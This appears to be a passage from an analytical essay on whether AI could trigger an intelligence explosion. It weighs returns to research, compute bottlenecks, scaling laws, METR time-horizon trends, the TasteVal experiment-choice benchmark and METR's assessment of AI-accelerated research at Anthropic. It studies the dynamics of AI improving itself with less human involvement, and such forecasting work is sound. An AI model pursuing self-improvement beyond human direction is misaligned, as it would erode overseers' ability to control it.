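| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.93 (0.40 to 2.2) |

The central values all put n below 1, where Naam's curves do not flatten. But Tadepalli's interval also includes the square law, at r = 0.5, though it excludes the cubic law.

How far r is from 1 matters as much as whether it is above or below 1. In this model, the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(r−1) each time cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, doubles. At r = 1.07, progress speeds up by 5% per doubling, which would be hard to notice for some time. At 1.9 it speeds up by 87%, and at 0.45 it slows by 32%. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Yudkowsky expected self-improving minds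 either to stall or to accelerate sharply, with only a narrow range of steady progress in between. An r close to 1 would make that range fairly wide in practice.

Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability separately, using the growth in time horizons and an assumption about how task lengths are distributed. His central estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them.

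The uncertainty comes mainly from the numerator, the rate of efficiency progress. Published estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten, and r rises in proportion to it. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

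The research inputs are hard to measure as well. AI companies do not publish enough about how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Labour and compute also grew together in the past, so it is easy to credit researchers with gains that more compute made possible. The value of r can also change. Tadepalli mentions easy improvements that are available only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If later improvements are harder to find than the historical trend implies, r will fall as the loop proceeds.

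### Would experiments run short of compute?

Even a high r may not be enough, because the simple equation leaves out compute for experiments, and the stock of chips is fixed in a software-only explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how well additional research labour can make up for this fixed supply of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can compensate for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

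Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and adding more labour could never get it past double. If σ is zero, output doesn't rise at all. With output capped like this, software would still improve, but the feedback from better AI to faster research would fade, whatever the r measured from past data.

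The paper supplies the best recent evidence for both sides, because its two models give opposite results. The baseline model counts all compute for experiments alike, and its estimates imply that labour and compute are strong substitutes, which would let the loop continue. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Its estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is close to zero, which would stop the loop. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether experiments on small AI models can show what will work on large ones.

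Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Small experiments may reveal little about methods that matter only at large scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better AI researchers might learn to extrapolate more. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, though this helps less if the experiments have to keep growing. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for limited compute for experiments, because his model covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers.

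Yudkowsky takes the fact that laboratories close at night as a sign that equipment isn't what limits their research. AI companies run their chips around the clock, so by the same test their research looks more like astronomy, where researchers wait for telescope time.

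## What do scaling laws and AI-assisted research show?

When Naam wrote his posts, there was little data on how AI performance depends on the effort put into it. Researchers have since measured one part of that relationship many times by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows.

In the best-known early example, from 2020, OpenAI researchers trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Under that formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

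In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that model size and data should grow together. They also added a floor to the formula for loss, a measure of prediction error, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would make some errors. By their fitted formula, halving the loss above that floor, the only part that can shrink, takes roughly 90 times the compute.

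A scaling law gives the return to compute while the methods stay the same. The work in Naam's model is research, which changes the methods. For example, developers who adopted DeepMind's finding got a lower loss from the same compute. A scaling law therefore doesn't measure Naam's difficulty exponent. If it did, and intelligence were 1 divided by the loss, the 2020 formula would give n = 20, and the reconstructed model would level off after barely more than one doubling.

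Loss also leaves out much of what recent methods have achieved. Developers first train a model on text (pretraining) and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. According to figures from his article, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, but nobody could have predicted these gains from the loss.

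### Naam's position in 2026

Naam still doesn't expect runaway self-improvement, and he now argues mainly from compute. *Two Hours of AI Optimism* outlines a talk he gave at the Abundance 360 conference in March 2026. He says there that a runaway loop would require each round to gain more intelligence than it puts in, and that "we see no evidence of that". He argues that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. He applies this formula to pretraining, reinforcement learning and the extra computing a model does while reasoning about a question.

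He also thinks the inputs will run short. Developers have nearly used up the human-written text on the internet, and training AI on material it generates itself works in narrow fields such as Go and coding but not yet in general. Spending on AI infrastructure was about $650 billion a year, and he suggested that it might double only once more before losses or debt forced companies to cut back. New data centres can wait five to seven years for a grid connection.

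Naam's conclusion has changed less than his evidence. In 2014 he argued from chemistry and left open how steeply the difficulty rises. A logarithmic return means that difficulty rises exponentially, which was the hardest case he considered then. He is also more impressed by the technology now. In *Everything You’ve Heard About AI is Wrong*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, he describes AI as perhaps humanity's greatest invention, though he expects several factors to limit its impact.

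The weakness in the newer argument is that a logarithmic return to compute is little evidence of the return to research. It would settle the matter only if better methods were unavailable, or if finding them became harder at a similar rate. Naam promised a separate article on why self-improvement will meet diminishing returns. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues for diminishing returns in research itself. It accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but predicts that friction will grow as developers add compute and AI agents, with more of the work repeated or lost. In the growth equation, that would mean a low λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated effort.

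Naam says in his talk that AI capability doubles about every seven months, which is exponential growth. But if compute grows exponentially and intelligence is its logarithm, intelligence should rise in a straight line. Both can be true because capability and intelligence are measured on different scales.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

The computer scientist Edward Felten ran into the same difficulty in an early 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above another should score about 64% in their games. The ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially.

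Felten asked whether designing machines might be like chess. If so, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. It would then increase over time T roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. He admitted that nobody could be sure of the comparison, but he had studied computational complexity more than most people and found it very plausible.

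Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* answers this type of argument, though it doesn't mention Felten. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 1,000 points improves its odds against a fixed opponent about 316-fold. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in odds, and Ord sees no obvious reason to treat either as the true measure of progress. Felten's equation depends on which one is used. If an AI's research output behaves like its odds of winning instead of its rating, a power of intelligence replaces the logarithm in the equation, and the outcome could be anything from slow growth to an explosion.

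A finite-time singularity does survive a change between these scales, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. This is little help in judging Naam's model, where the question is usually how fast the gains shrink over a finite range.

Naam's argument is less vulnerable because he defines intelligence as research ability. Suppose we square every mind's intelligence score, so that 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 4 and 16. The mind now scored 4 still does only twice the work of the mind scored 1 and still designs the same successor, so the new scores cannot turn self-improvement that fizzles out into a runaway process.

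The definition keeps the model's logic sound, but it doesn't make n easier to measure. Test results are ratings, percentages or hours, none of which measures an amount of research. An AI that doubles its score might do 10% more research, or ten times as much.

### How fast are the methods improving?

Algorithmic progress comes closest to the quantity Naam's model needs, because it measures what research achieves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach the same performance falls about sixfold each year.

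To work out n from a growth rate like this, we also need to know how fast research effort grew. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, effort must have grown about sixfold a year if n is 1, 36-fold under Naam's square law, and 216-fold under the cubic law. The last two rates are far faster than AI companies have been adding staff and chips. So the estimate fits badly with the square law, as long as efficiency is a fair stand-in for research ability. But it is only one of several estimates, and they differ widely. If efficiency only doubled each year, fourfold growth in effort would be consistent with n = 2.

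Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. This weakens Naam's logarithm as a forecast, because the logarithm covers only the progress that comes from more compute. Kaplan's claim doesn't determine n, because he gives no figure for how much research the progress took. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the better methods are partly due to the chips used to test them.

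### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also tracks capability by giving models tasks that skilled people have done and rating each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

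The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a large systematic error. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

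Even an exact trend would show only the pace of progress, not how much of it came from companies' increased spending on staff, data and chips over the same period. Time horizons are also a poor measure of research ability. If an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it will complete a 69-hour task about half the time, which gives it a time horizon of 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon to about 138 hours, and removing the errors makes it infinite. Ord makes this point about time horizons in general. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

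Some of METR's newer tasks suggest that AI may lag on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Choosing what to research is hard to check, and AI would have to do it well to improve itself without people.

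### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a narrower form of research judgement, whether AI can choose good experiments for a given problem. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks and kept them private so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

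The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a human run cost $9,123.

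Judged by their final scores after 40 hours, models had doubled their performance only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This is probably partly because scores flatten late in a run, so a slightly better result can represent a large saving in compute. As with Elo, how fast progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it.

Another reason for caution is that the tasks came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models were roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Also, none of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones.

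TasteVal tests only one half of Naam's loop: whether a more capable mind gets more research done. Jaffe and Sherburn found that gains in general ability do help models get more out of their experiments. TasteVal doesn't measure how much research it took to build each model.

To test the whole loop, Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the growth model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, AI can sustain algorithmic progress by itself only if each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises effective research effort by about 17%. The economists had estimated a gain of about 9%, without counting better choice of experiments. By Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, better choices make experimental compute go about 16% further per point. When they added this effect, progress sustained itself across most of the plausible range,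 provided that AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these results naive extrapolations, and the calculation assumes that results from one chip carry over to research at a far larger scale. Still, it is one of the few attempts to test the loop with measured numbers on both sides.

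### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

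Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two.

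Analysts disagree about how much of this acceleration is due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of this compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both had grown 1.9-fold, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only about 1.4 times as fast. Counting the compute in this way cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

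Whether the faster pace would last matters more for Naam's argument, since progress can surge at first even when returns diminish. Suppose the square law holds, λ is 0.5, and research effort stops growing once it has doubled the pace. Progress would then slow to its old pace by the time efficiency had doubled. That would take about three months at a starting rate of 36-fold a year, which is twice as many doublings a year as Ho and colleagues estimate. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort would keep rising with efficiency, and progress would return to its old pace only after efficiency had quadrupled, which would take about seven months. Anthropic's pace has not visibly fallen back, but its inputs kept growing, so this isn't a fair test.

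METR's team looked for obstacles to further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent it. This counts against Naam, at least for the near future. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that analysis.

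In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their compute, and gave a first set for Anthropic. A few years of such figures from several companies, combined with a consistent measure of algorithmic progress, would let researchers estimate n much better than anyone can now.
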